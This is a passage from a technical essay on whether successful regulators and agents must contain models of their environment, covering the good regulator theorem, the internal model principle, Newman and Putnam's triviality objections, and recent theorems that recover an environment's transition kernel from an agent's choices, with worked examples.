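|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three are one-to-one, that is, they take a different action in each state, so anyone who knows which regulator is in use can work out the state from the action. This property is an invariant of the optimal regulators, so it would be correct to predict that the action carries full information about the state. The pairing of actions with states varies among them. Simplicity plays no part here either. No two actions give the same outcome in the same state, so an optimal regulator has no actions to randomise between.

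The "model" in this game is a set of labels for the current state. It doesn't represent how the state arose or what will happen next, since the game has no next state. It also needn't resemble the system. A regulator that copies the state, taking action 0 in state 0, 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, produces outcomes 0, 2 and 1. Their entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible, so this regulator does no better than one that always takes action 0.

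Now replace action 2 with a reset, which gives outcome 0 in every state. Actions 0 and 1 work as before. In this reset game, the only outcome a regulator can guarantee is 0, and four policies without randomness do so:

| Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Different actions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset | reset | reset | 1 |
| 0 | reset | reset | 2 |
| reset | reset | 1 | 2 |
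| 0 | reset | 1 | 3 |

Each of these policies is a function from states to actions, so all four count as models in Conant and Ashby's sense. But the regulator that always resets would work equally well if it couldn't detect the state, and its actions carry no information about the state. The four policies share only the reset in state 1. They are also equally simple by Conant and Ashby's definition, which excludes only randomness, such as tossing a coin between action 0 and the reset in state 0.

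Thobani gives a similar example with a golf putter. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest regulator therefore holds the putter at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. The angle is a function of the hole's location only because it never changes, and Thobani sees no interesting sense in which it models the location.

### Why the homomorphism is weak

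In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claim that the best and simplest regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system. The word is wrong in general, because an isomorphism never merges states and the regulator that always resets merges all three. "Homomorphism" is closer, but it still suggests more than the theorem proves.

The homomorphism between the even-number machines had to preserve every transition. Conant and Ashby discuss a definition of this kind, which requires two machines to match in their inputs, internal states and outputs. They also discuss looser definitions, and remark that one might seem able to make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definition.

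The definition they attach to the theorem is one of the loose ones. It resembles their "Black Box" case, which ignores internal states altogether. If an input *i* puts the system in state σ(*i*) and makes the regulator take action ρ(*i*), the requirement is that

ρ(*i*) = *h*(σ(*i*))

for some function *h*. There are no transitions for *h* to preserve, and it can merge any states. With three states and three actions there are 27 such functions, and every one qualifies. Three of them are optimal in the addition game and four in the reset game. The rest are equally good "models" and worse regulators, so finding that a device is a model in this sense is no evidence that it regulates well.

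The theorem doesn't cover all optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some are not models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. Thobani questions this, because a device without noise could take more work to build than a noisy one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from similar doubts in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* and give a different theorem, about how an observer can interpret a regulator.

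Other critics have been harsher. The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment on Wentworth's post, got stuck on the paper's unusual notation and unclear hypotheses, and stated his own guess at the theorem's core. Wentworth called the paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Jonathan Richens and colleagues, who later proved a theorem about world models, take the good regulator theorem to show only that the policy is deterministic. That seems right for the proof as Conant and Ashby wrote it.

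### The best case for the original theorem

In the proof, the regulator has direct access to the system's state, so it is hardly surprising that its action depends on that state. Wentworth also suggests, in their defence, that Conant and Ashby meant something less trivial, in which the regulator receives some raw input X that is enough to work out the state.

Suppose that in the addition game the regulator receives a photograph of a card with the state written on it. Thousands of photographs can show the same card, in different light and from different angles. If two photographs of the same card led to different actions, they would lead to different outcomes and raise the entropy. An optimal regulator must therefore respond only to the number on the card. The equation above supports Wentworth's guess about what Conant and Ashby intended, because it requires two inputs that put the system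 in the same state to produce the same action.

This constrains the regulator's behaviour but not how it works internally. One regulator might first identify the number and then look up an action. Another might store a huge table that pairs every possible photograph with an action, and never represent the number. Wentworth concludes that the simplest optimal regulators are all *equivalent* to one that reconstructs the state, but they need not reconstruct it themselves.

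The argument extends to blurred photographs, which leave the regulator unsure of the state. Let *P*(*s*|*x*) be the probability of state *s* given input *x*. The full set of these probabilities for a given input is the posterior distribution. A regulator that maximises expected utility should respond to *x* with the action *r* that maximises

Σ *P*(*s*|*x*) *U*(*r*, *s*),

where *U*(*r*, *s*) is the expected utility of taking action *r* in state *s*. The input appears only in the posterior, so two inputs with the same posterior pose the same problem. A regulator with no unnecessary variation will take the same action in response to both.

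Wentworth wasn't sure whether this holds for regulators that minimise entropy, because they can't treat each input separately. If one input always leads to outcome 0 and another always leads to outcome 1, there is no uncertainty after either input, but the overall entropy is 1 bit if the inputs are equally likely. Harwood proved that it does hold in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. If a regulator responds to two inputs that have the same posterior with actions that give different outcome probabilities, using one of those actions for both inputs gives lower entropy, again because entropy is concave. His proof also drops the assumption that optimal regulators all produce the same outcome probabilities, and allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has acted.

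Harwood classifies the original theorem, Wentworth's version for blurred inputs and his own result as "behavioural". They constrain how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, and any internal structure that produces the required outputs satisfies them. A commenter objected that the results don't apply to an ordinary room thermostat, which measures the temperature it controls and needs no model. Harwood replied that he thought of the set-up as a toy model and wasn't trying to build better thermostats.

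### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth added a memory to the regulator in order to reach a conclusion about its internals. The regulator receives an input X, stores something about it in a memory M, and then loses access to X. Later it receives a second input Y and chooses its action using only M and Y. Y determines how actions and states lead to outcomes, so Wentworth describes it as choosing which game the regulator will play. It gives no information about the system's state.

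The theorem has four conditions. The regulator must maximise expected utility. Information must arrive in stages, so that the regulator has to keep some of it in memory until it acts. The memory must hold as little information as optimal play allows, which makes it an information bottleneck. Finally, for any two inputs that give different posteriors, the set of games must include at least one in which the best way to play differs between them.

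For the proof, call a rule that gives the regulator's action in every possible game a strategy, and suppose at first that there is only one best strategy for each input. If two inputs give the same posterior, they pose the same problem in every game, so they have the same best strategy. If they give different posteriors, the richness condition guarantees that their best strategies differ in some game. The regulator no longer has X when it acts, so it can follow different strategies only if its memory is different. Different posteriors therefore require different memories. Inputs with the same posterior need only one memory between them, and a regulator that stores as little as possible will not use two. So

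M(*x*) = M(*x′*) exactly when *P*(*s*|*x*) = *P*(*s*|*x′*) for every state *s*.

Suppose an agent learns about conditions upstream of a town. Later, someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if the river floods, at a price of either 30 or 65 cents. To maximise its expected winnings, it should buy whenever the chance of a flood is higher than the price in dollars.

| Conditions upstream | Chance of a flood | At 30 cents | At 65 cents | Memory |
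|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 80% | buy | buy | A |
| Melting snow | 80% | buy | buy | A |
| Light rain | 50% | buy | refuse | B |
| Dry weather | 10% | refuse | refuse | C |

The agent needs three memories. It has to tell light rain from dry weather in case the price is 30 cents, but it never has to tell heavy rain from melting snow, so the smallest sufficient memory doesn't distinguish them. If the price were always 65 cents, the agent would refuse after both light rain and dry weather, and two memories would be enough. The richness condition would then fail, and the memory would no longer determine the chance of a flood.

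Two prices are enough here because only three posteriors can occur. If the chance of a flood could take any value between 0 and 100%, the condition would require a possible price between any two of those values. The result also depends on what counts as the system. If some tickets paid out on snowfall, the theorist would have to include snow in the state, and heavy rain and melting snow would no longer give the same posterior.

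Wentworth says that the conclusion survives if some inputs have several best strategies, though he doesn't work through the details. To force the agent to keep different memories for two posteriors, the richness condition must then require a game in which no action is best under both. Different sets of best actions aren't enough. Suppose the only price is 50 cents, and the agent should buy after heavy rain, should refuse after dry weather, and is indifferent after light rain. Each posterior has a different set of best actions, but two memories suffice because the agent can treat light rain in the same way as either of the others.

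### A belief or a plan?

Wentworth concludes that M is "isomorphic" to the posterior distribution, and that only the way the memory encodes it can vary. The proof supports this if "isomorphic" means a one-to-one relabelling. It fixes how many memory states the agent has and which inputs lead to the same one. Because these are facts about internal states, Wentworth's theorem supports a conclusion about the agent's model of the world, whereas the original theorem supports one only about its behaviour.

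The relabelling can be arbitrary. The agent by the river might store the figures 80%, 50% and 10%, or the letters A, B and C, or three unrelated patterns of neural activity. The theorem doesn't require similar probabilities to have similar codes, or the codes to allow any arithmetic. A researcher looking inside the agent for a quantity that rises with the chance of a flood might not find one, even if the agent met all four conditions.

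The memory might not look like a belief. The agent could store one of three instructions: "buy at either price", "buy only at 30 cents" or "never buy". These correspond one-to-one with the three posteriors, as they must, because the proof matches posteriors to strategies. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether the agent remembers how likely a flood is or what to do. Offering the agent a new price could reveal the difference. At 45 cents, an agent that stored "50%" has what it needs to see that it should buy, while an agent that stored "buy only at 30 cents" would wrongly refuse. But adding 45 cents to the original set of games wouldn't settle which kind of memory the agent has, since it could store longer instructions.

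The two halves of the equivalence rest on different conditions, and the second is less safe to assume of a trained system. Optimal play in a rich set of games ensures that different posteriors have different memories, so someone who knew the code could recover the posterior from the memory. Only the limit on storage ensures that the memory holds nothing else. The network that van Rossem and Saxe trained on the even-number task kept more states than it needed, which suggests that training doesn't reliably enforce such a limit. Without the limit, the theorem fixes the memory only up to a homomorphism. The memory maps onto the posterior, but it may also record whether the danger came from rain or snow.

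One commenter on Wentworth's post proposed applying the theorem to neural networks, but cautioned that training data may not be varied enough to make every difference between posteriors matter. In that case, the commenter expected a network to store whatever had affected its performance so far in training. Wentworth agreed with the outline. He added that anyone applying the theorem to a particular network would first have to decide which parts of the set-up correspond to the system, the memory, the two inputs and the outcome, and that the answer would vary by architecture. He also said he had moved on to a question he considered more promising, namely when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment as well as the environment's input-output behaviour.

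## Is a model that an observer can map onto a system really in it?

Wentworth's theorem assumes a varied set of games and a memory that holds no more than it needs. Virgo and colleagues assume only that the agent regulates successfully. They show that an observer can always interpret the agent's states as beliefs about its environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive. They don't show that the agent stores anything in particular.

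### Beliefs from a regulating set

The theorem treats the agent and its environment as two coupled deterministic machines. At each step, the agent's state *x* determines an action *r*(*x*). In response, the environment moves from state *y* to state *y′* and sends the agent a sensor reading *s*. The agent then moves to state *u*(*x*, *s*).

An observer chooses a "good set" of acceptable pairs (*x*, *y*). Because the good set contains pairs, it can describe a device that controls a room's temperature or an animal that controls its own. A regulating set *R* is a non-empty set of good pairs that the two machines never leave once in it. The agent counts as a good regulator if at least one such set exists, so it only has to succeed from one starting point.

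Suppose a thermostat has two states, "on" and "off", and the observer accepts temperatures from 18°C to 21°C. The room warms by 1°C per step when the thermostat is on and cools by 1°C per step when it is off. After each change, a sensor detects whether the temperature is at least 20°C. If it is, the thermostat's next state is "off", and otherwise it is "on". If the thermostat starts on at 19°C, the room warms to 20°C, the thermostat turns off, the room cools to 19°C, and the cycle repeats. The pairs (on, 19°C) and (off, 20°C) form a regulating set.

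The belief map assigns to each agent state the environment states that occur with it in *R*:

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

The same thermostat has several regulating sets, each with its own belief map:

| Regulating set | Temperatures assigned to "on" | Temperatures assigned to "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 19 | 20 |
| Intermediate | 18, 19 | 20, 21 |
| Largest | 18, 19, 20 | 19, 20, 21 |

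To see whether such beliefs change consistently, imagine someone who knows only that the environment's state is somewhere in a set *B*. This person takes action *a* and receives reading *s*. The new state must be one that some member of *B* would lead to under *a* while producing *s*. Call the set of these states update(*B*, *a*, *s*). A belief map is consistent if, for every *x* and *s*,

update(ψ(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*) ⊆ ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)).

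The new belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, which amounts to forgetting, but it can't rule out anything the evidence leaves open. In the intermediate case, "on" means 18°C or 19°C, so after a step of heating the room must be at 19°C or 20°C. A reading of "at least 20°C" leaves only 20°C. The thermostat then turns off, and "off" means 20°C or 21°C, which is vaguer than the evidence allows but consistent with it because it still includes 20°C.

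Regulation and consistent updating can be shown to be the same condition as follows. The machines never leave *R* if and only if every pair in *R* leads to a pair in *R*. By the definition of ψ, this means that if *y* is in ψ(*x*), the next environment state *y′* is in ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)), where *s* is the reading that accompanies *y′*. For a given reading *s*, the states *y′* that arise in this way are exactly those in update(ψ(*x*), *r*(*x*), *s*). The condition is therefore the same as consistency, and each step can be reversed. Similarly, *R* lies inside the good set if and only if, in every agent state, all the environment states the agent "believes" possible are acceptable.

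Virgo and colleagues describe the belief map as the regulating set "in disguise". This makes the theorem very general, but it also means that saying an agent has such a map adds nothing to saying that it regulates. Even a lookup table that regulates has one. The map also depends on which regulating set the observer picks. The thermostat has nine within the same good set. In all nine, 19°C is possible when the thermostat is on and 20°C is possible when it is off, so those are invariants. Whether 18°C is possible when it is on varies from one set to another.

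### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. It succeeds if the door stays open, so the theorem gives it a model. Its single state is paired with every environment state in the regulating set *R*, so its belief is always "the environment is somewhere in *R*". This belief is consistent because the environment never leaves *R*. The doorstop's state carries no information about which part of *R* the environment is in, however complicated the environment might be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously.

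Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who interviews witnesses and eliminates suspects. The detective's states change with the evidence, so a belief map would reflect what the detective has found out. Many of the simple robots studied in artificial life fall in between, because they rely partly on their own states and partly on how their bodies and surroundings behave. Conant and Ashby inferred from their theorem that anyone designing a regulator should begin with a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that inference for their own theorem, since someone designing a doorstop doesn't need a model.

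On their view, the model belongs partly to the observer, who decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. The theorem doesn't require the model to be of the agent's real surroundings. If the agent could regulate some imaginary environment, an observer can interpret it as having a model of that one. They don't think the observer's choices are arbitrary, though, because an interpretation is possible only if the system's dynamics contain the right pattern. That defence is fair, but the only pattern this theorem requires is successful regulation.

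### Dynamics that a controller must copy

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, makes a stronger claim about a narrower class of systems. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) quotes Francis and Wonham's statement that a controller must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure" of the signals it has to deal with. The original result applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up. The controller must make the error shrink to zero, even if the properties of the controlled system change somewhat.

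Consider a heated room with a window open. Let *e* be the room's temperature minus the target, and let *u* be the heating. Half the error persists from one step to the next, and the window takes away 2 degrees per step:

next *e* = 0.5*e* + *u* − 2.

One controller could set the heating to −*e*, so that it heats in proportion to how cold the room is. Another could detect the open window and supply exactly 2 degrees of heating. A third could keep a running total *m* of all past errors and set the heating to −*m*/4. This last controller is an integrator. Here are the errors that remain in the long run, first with the heater at full strength and then after it has weakened to 80%:

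| Controller | Full strength | 80% strength |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −1.33 | −1.54 |
| Window detector | 0 | −0.8 |
| Integrator | 0 | 0 |

The integrator's total can settle only if the error is zero. With the heater at full strength, the total settles at −8, which gives 2 degrees of heating. With the weakened heater, it settles at −10, which would give 2.5 degrees at full strength but now gives 2.

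A controller that receives only the error needs an integrator for this job. Once the error is zero, the controller's input is zero, yet it must keep supplying heat, so it has to generate a constant output without input. With no input, a linear controller's state is multiplied by a fixed matrix at each step. If the matrix multiplies some pattern in the state by a number λ, then λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and after *t* steps the pattern has been multiplied by λ*ᵗ*. The controller's output is built from terms of this kind, so a constant nonzero output requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which an integrator has.

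The same reasoning applies to a disturbance that rises and falls as a sine wave. Suppose it repeats the values 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, so that each value is the previous one minus the one before that. To cancel it, the controller has to produce a wave with a period of six steps while its input is zero. An integrator alone can't do this, because the controller needs the pair of eigenvalues (1 ± *i*√3)/2, which belong to an oscillator with that period.

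These eigenvalues are a real prediction about the inside of the controller. One engineer might store an oscillator's state as two numbers *p* and *q*, and another as *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. The matrices would look different but have the same eigenvalues, because a linear change of coordinates doesn't alter them. Even an invertible nonlinear recoding preserves the six-step period. Someone who opened the controller could therefore check for the oscillator without knowing how the engineer had encoded its state.

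The prediction is still limited. The required eigenvalues are usually only some of the controller's, because it also contains other parts, such as one that keeps the whole loop stable. The integrator's contents also need not describe the window. With the same window open, its total was −8 for one heater and −10 for the other, because the total tracks the heating command needed. The controller copies how the disturbance changes over time, and a constant disturbance doesn't change.

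According to Bin and colleagues, engineers mostly use the principle to design controllers, while biologists use it to work out what to look for in an organism. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* finds food by adapting to step changes in the concentration of a chemical, meaning changes after which the concentration stays constant. If the adaptation is perfect and robust, the principle gives biologists a reason to look for an integrator in the cell's chemistry.

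Nonlinear systems complicate the prediction. If the action needed to cancel a disturbance is proportional to the disturbance's square, cancelling a sine wave requires a control signal at twice its frequency. The controller must generate that signal, so a copy of the original oscillator isn't enough. Control theorists have extended the principle to many nonlinear systems, but only under further conditions.

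### What the general version assumes

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, stated a version that uses only sets and functions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind this line of work:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Separate components | An environment that nothing else affects, a "plant" to be controlled, and a controller that observes the plant's full state |
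| Regulation | From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches target states and stays in them |
| Autonomy | Once there, the controller's next state depends only on its present state |
| Matching | Once there, each environment state occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller |

Matching supplies a function from environment states to controller states, and autonomy ensures that the controller's states follow a rule of their own. Moving the environment forward one step and then applying the function therefore gives the same result as applying the function and then moving the controller forward. This makes the function a homomorphism, like the one between the even-number machines. It preserves transitions, whereas Conant and Ashby's map had none to preserve. The function may still map several environment states, or even all of them, to the same controller state.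 Wonham rules this out by also assuming that the environment's state can be determined from the sequence of controller states. The function is then one-to-one, and the controller's dynamics contain a full copy of the environment's.

Baltieri and colleagues find the matching assumption hard to motivate. Without it, the first three assumptions show only that the controller models the entire system, including the controller itself. They also point out that many controllers violate autonomy. For example, if noise keeps changing the temperature and the goal is to hold it within a margin, the controller has to keep reacting even while the temperature is acceptable. Wonham can derive autonomy from robustness, but only by assuming that the possible changes to the environment and plant are varied enough to take each through all its states.

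The general version builds much of its conclusion into these assumptions. A reader of the blog post *The Internal Model Principle* complained that the theorem seemed to assume what it set out to prove. The author largely agreed, but found Wonham's claim that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they are working properly interesting. A sequel, *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, explains that the author's aim was to find out whether the principle is a selection theorem. The linear version fits that description better because it derives the eigenvalue from the output the controller must produce, though it also assumes that the controller sees only the error. The general proof does not use that output.

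Baltieri and colleagues connect the principle to belief maps. If a function from environment to controller preserves the dynamics, an observer can interpret each controller state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states mapped to it. These beliefs never overlap, because each environment state maps to only one controller state. In the thermostat's largest regulating set, the beliefs do overlap, since "on" and "off" both allow 19°C and 20°C, so its belief map doesn't come from any such function. Requiring a belief interpretation is therefore weaker than requiring a function that preserves the dynamics.

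### An amount of information instead of a map

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, doesn't require a map at all. Let *K*(*W*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world, *K*(*R*) the same for the regulator, and *K*(*W*, *R*) the length of the shortest program that describes both. The information they share is

*M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*).

*M* is the number of bits one saves in describing the world if one already has the regulator. For Ruffini, a regulator contains a model of the world if *M* is greater than zero, up to a small margin. He measures the regulator's success by Δ, the number of bits by which it shortens the best description of the world's output, compared with a run in which it does nothing. A thermostat that turns an erratic record of temperatures into a nearly constant one has a large Δ.

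He then considers every pair of world and regulator that could have produced the observed output, and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. The probability of any particular pair is at most

*C* · 2^(*M* − Δ),

where *C* is a constant. If Δ is 100 bits and a pair shares only 90, the bound is about a thousandth of what it would be if the pair shared 100.

The bound applies to one pair at a time. Ruffini infers that low shared information is improbable overall, but this doesn't follow from the bound alone, because a huge number of improbable pairs can have a high total probability. The prior is also an assumption, and training or evolution may not favour short programs as the prior does. No algorithm can compute *K* exactly for every input.

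One advantage of *M* is that it hardly changes when someone rewrites the regulator in another programming language or applies a simple recoding. But two regulators could each share 100 bits with the world, and those bits could be about different facts. From a large *M*, a researcher would learn that there was something to find in the regulator, but not what it was or how to read it.

### Mappings that are too easy to find

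If observers may choose any mapping they like, they can find almost any structure in almost anything. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, and Russell conceded it. Newman's point was that any collection with enough members has any structure one likes, if the relations between its members can be arbitrary. Suppose three towns lie along a road, so that A is next to B and B is next to C, but A isn't next to C. Any three pebbles share this structure, because one can simply list two pairs of pebbles and call them "neighbours". Saying that some such relation exists therefore adds little to saying that there are three pebbles. If neighbours have to touch, however, the pebbles share the towns' structure only when exactly two pairs touch, as in a row but not in a tight cluster.

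The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Light, heat and gravity affect a rock differently at each moment, so he assumed that it never returns to exactly the same physical state. An automaton that alternates between states A and B can then be mapped onto the rock by labelling the rock's physical states at moments 1, 3 and 5 "A", and those at moments 2, 4 and 6 "B". Under this mapping, the rock also alternates between A and B. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded that anything with the right outward behaviour also has the right internal states under some mapping. If he was right, the model reading of a selection theorem adds nothing to the behavioural reading.

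David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and in response to other inputs.

Suppose the thermostat is replaced with a timer that ignores the temperature and turns the heater on and off at alternate steps. If both devices start with the heater on and the room at 19°C, they behave identically as long as nothing disturbs the room, and the smallest belief map fits both. Now suppose a draught cools the room to 18°C while the heater is on. One step later the room is at 19°C. The thermostat keeps the heater on and brings the room back to 20°C, whereas the timer turns it off and keeps the room alternating between 18°C and 19°C. The timer doesn't follow the thermostat's rule, but no observation of the undisturbed room would have revealed this.

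Chalmers also found that the counterfactual requirement isn't enough by itself. If a system contains a clock that never repeats a state and a part that records how things started, an observer can group their combined states so that they match an automaton without inputs, whichever state the automaton starts in. Thobani uses this against the internal model principle. In his example, the waves hitting a beach alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws a rock up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock then stays there, and its radioactive emissions serve as a clock. Its location and the time together determine the height of every later wave, so an observer can group the rock's states into "high" and "low" and satisfy the principle's definition of a model.

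Thobani objects that the observer defined these groups by looking at the waves. To predict the waves from the rock, one would need another way to tell which group the rock is in, and a list of the clock's states would be endless. For waves this simple, one can just check whether the number of clock ticks is even, so the rock and its clock would be a usable but weak model. If the waves followed a complicated rule, the rock would supply only the time and the height of the first wave, and the prediction would come from the person decoding it, who would have to calculate the waves' whole course.

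Limiting the complexity of the mapping therefore makes a match more informative. For example, suppose a device with three switches passes once through each of its eight settings, while some target is either high or low at each of those eight moments. The target has 2⁸ = 256 possible histories. If the observer can freely label each setting high or low, there is a labelling to fit any history, so a match is no evidence about the device. If the label has to follow a single switch, either directly or in reverse, there are only six labellings, and they fit at most six of the 256 histories.

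Chalmers proposed a further restriction that when a state has several components, each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. An automaton that stores the temperature and the time of day would then need one part for each. Matching each combination of temperature and time to a single undivided physical state would no longer be enough.

Even a simple mapping that holds under many conditions may not show that the agent has a model. Thobani's other example is a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length tracks the height of the ground under the wheel. This mapping holds across different terrain, but only because the ground is pushing on the spring at that moment. If the wheel leaves the ground, the spring carries no information about what comes next. Thobani suggests that a model should be able to run at least partly without input from its target, and that the agent should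 use the model's predictions to guide its actions. Researchers who match neural networks to simpler algorithms using a method called causal abstraction have the same difficulty choosing which mappings to allow.

The oscillator from the internal model principle meets these demands. An engineer can find its two numbers by measuring the controller, without measuring the disturbance. If the error signal is cut off once regulation is perfect, the oscillator keeps producing the cancelling wave. Shifting its stored state by one step of the cycle makes the control signal one step early or late, and the error returns.

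## How much of its environment can be recovered from an agent's choices?

An observer who can choose any mapping can find a model in almost anything. A recent group of theorems removes most of this freedom by specifying in advance that the observer must find the environment's transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The observer must work out the kernel from the agent's choices, using the same procedure for every agent.

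### Making an agent bet on its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem that most of the others build on. The agent chooses each action based on the goal it is given and the history so far. It sees the environment's state exactly and never randomises. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.

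A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is a form of regret, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible.

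Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3 at each push. Its goal is to press a blue or red button and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed blue and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than *k* times. The buttons have no other effect. The robot can always get back to the closed door and has no deadline, so its chance of success depends only on which button it presses and how likely the door is to open at each push.

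| *k* | Chance of success after blue | Chance of success after red | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | blue |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | blue |

An optimal robot switches from red to blue between *k* = 2 and *k* = 3 only if the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36. Anyone who knows that the robot is optimal can estimate this probability from its first button presses, without watching it push the door. The robot can't learn the probability by experiment, because it has to choose red or blue before its first push. Its choices under similar goals for every state, action and next state reveal the whole transition kernel.

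Deeper goals give narrower ranges. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is off by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.3, δ = 0.02 and goals up to depth 100, the error is at most 0.066. Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), its choices reveal the probability to within about 0.02 if it maintains that success rate for goals up to depth 10,000. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If *P* is 0.001, the bound for δ = 0.02 and depth 100 is 0.0045, over four times the probability itself, so an agent this competent may have no useful estimate of how likely the event is.

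The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that none exists for agents that care only about the next state. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were. An optimal short-sighted agent's choices therefore can't rule out any value for a given transition probability. They can show only that one action is at least as likely as another to lead to some state.

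Few real agents do well on every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, so the theorem's bound was useless. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the kernel with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Average performance, random choices and hidden states

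Nayebi proved a version for agents that may randomise and whose regret only has to be low on average over all these either-or goals. The proof treats each goal as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that always chose the worse side would succeed a third as often as one that always chose the better side, which is a regret of 2/3. If it chooses the worse side with probability *w*, its regret is 2*w*/3, so a regret of 0.02 means that *w* is 0.03. But if the odds are nearly even, the agent can choose the worse side with almost no regret, so we can infer little from its choice.

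Nayebi therefore picks a margin μ, and uses regret to limit mistakes only on bets where the better side's chance is at least 0.5 + μ. The average error in the recovered kernel is then at most

*t*/√*n* + (average regret)/*c* + terms of order 1/*n*,

where *t* = √((1 + 2μ)/(1 − 2μ)) and *c* = 4μ/(1 + 2μ). With a margin of 0.25, *t* is 1.73 and *c* is 2/3. At depth 100 and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is 0.173 + 0.03, or about 0.20, plus the smaller terms.

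That is a weak guarantee in all but the smallest worlds. In a world with ten states, someone who guessed 10% for every transition would have an average error of at most 0.18. Nayebi also gives a sharper bound that depends on the transition probabilities. For ten states, it is at most 0.13 plus the smaller terms. Deeper goals reduce only the first term, which falls to 0.017 at depth 10,000, while the 0.03 due to regret remains.

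*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows agents to randomise, but requires them to do well on every goal, with δ below 1/2. The proof can't cover higher failure rates, because an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin wins any of these bets half the time. Its failure rate is therefore never above 1/2, even though its choices carry no information about the environment.

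Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the robot must bet either that the door will open on the first push or that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. The chance of three failures is 0.7³ = 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 chance that the door opens on the first push, while the chance of four is 0.7⁴ = 0.240, which is lower. An optimal robot will therefore bet on three failures but not on four. From those two choices alone, an observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318.

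Cifuentes' theorem for randomising agents still holds when the agent can't see the state, even if all states look identical to it. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve them without noticing. With no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually try the relevant action in the relevant state as many times as it needs to. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it picks a side of the bet. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and suggests that it might fail if delays were penalised. The theorem does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, since an agent that always observes the same thing can then be optimal without knowing the kernel.

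### Two kernels that recommend the same actions

All these goals mention the state that an action leads to. In reinforcement learning, the reward more often depends only on the current state and the action taken there. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, finds that even knowing the optimal actions for every possible reward of this kind is usually not enough to determine the kernel.

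Imagine a boat that is always in one of two bays, north or south. Every hour its pilot either drifts or steers, and the currents then carry the boat to one of the bays. The pilot earns 1 for each hour that begins in the north bay, pays 0.2 for each hour of steering, and discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 per hour. Here are two kernels, *P* and *P′*, and what each implies if the pilot always steers:

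| | Kernel *P* | Kernel *P′* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of north next, from north (drift, steer) | 0.30, 0.66 | 0.25, 0.65 |
| Chance of north next, from south (drift, steer) | 0.40, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.80 |
| Amount that steering adds to this chance (from north, from south) | 0.36, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.30 |
| Value of being in the north instead of the south | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Gain from steering, before its cost (from north, from south) | 0.286, 0.214 | 0.286, 0.214 |

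The gain from steering is the discount factor times the increase in the chance of being in the north, times the value of being in the north instead of the south. Steering has more effect under *P′*, but being in the north is worth exactly a tenth less, and the two differences cancel. The gain outweighs the steering penalty of 0.2 in both bays under both kernels. If the penalty were 0.25, the pilot should steer in the north and drift in the south under both kernels.

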